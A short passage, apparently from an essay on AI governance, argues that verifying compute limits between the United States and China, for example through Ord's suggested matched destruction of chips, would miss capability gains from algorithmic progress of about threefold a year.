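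Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to check from outside. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on runways for the other side's spy planes to see. He suggests that the United States and China could destroy matching numbers of chips. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow 27-fold in three years on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly with less computing power for experiments, but nobody knows how much more slowly. Inspectors could confirm that both countries had kept to the limit and still not know how much more capable their AI had become.
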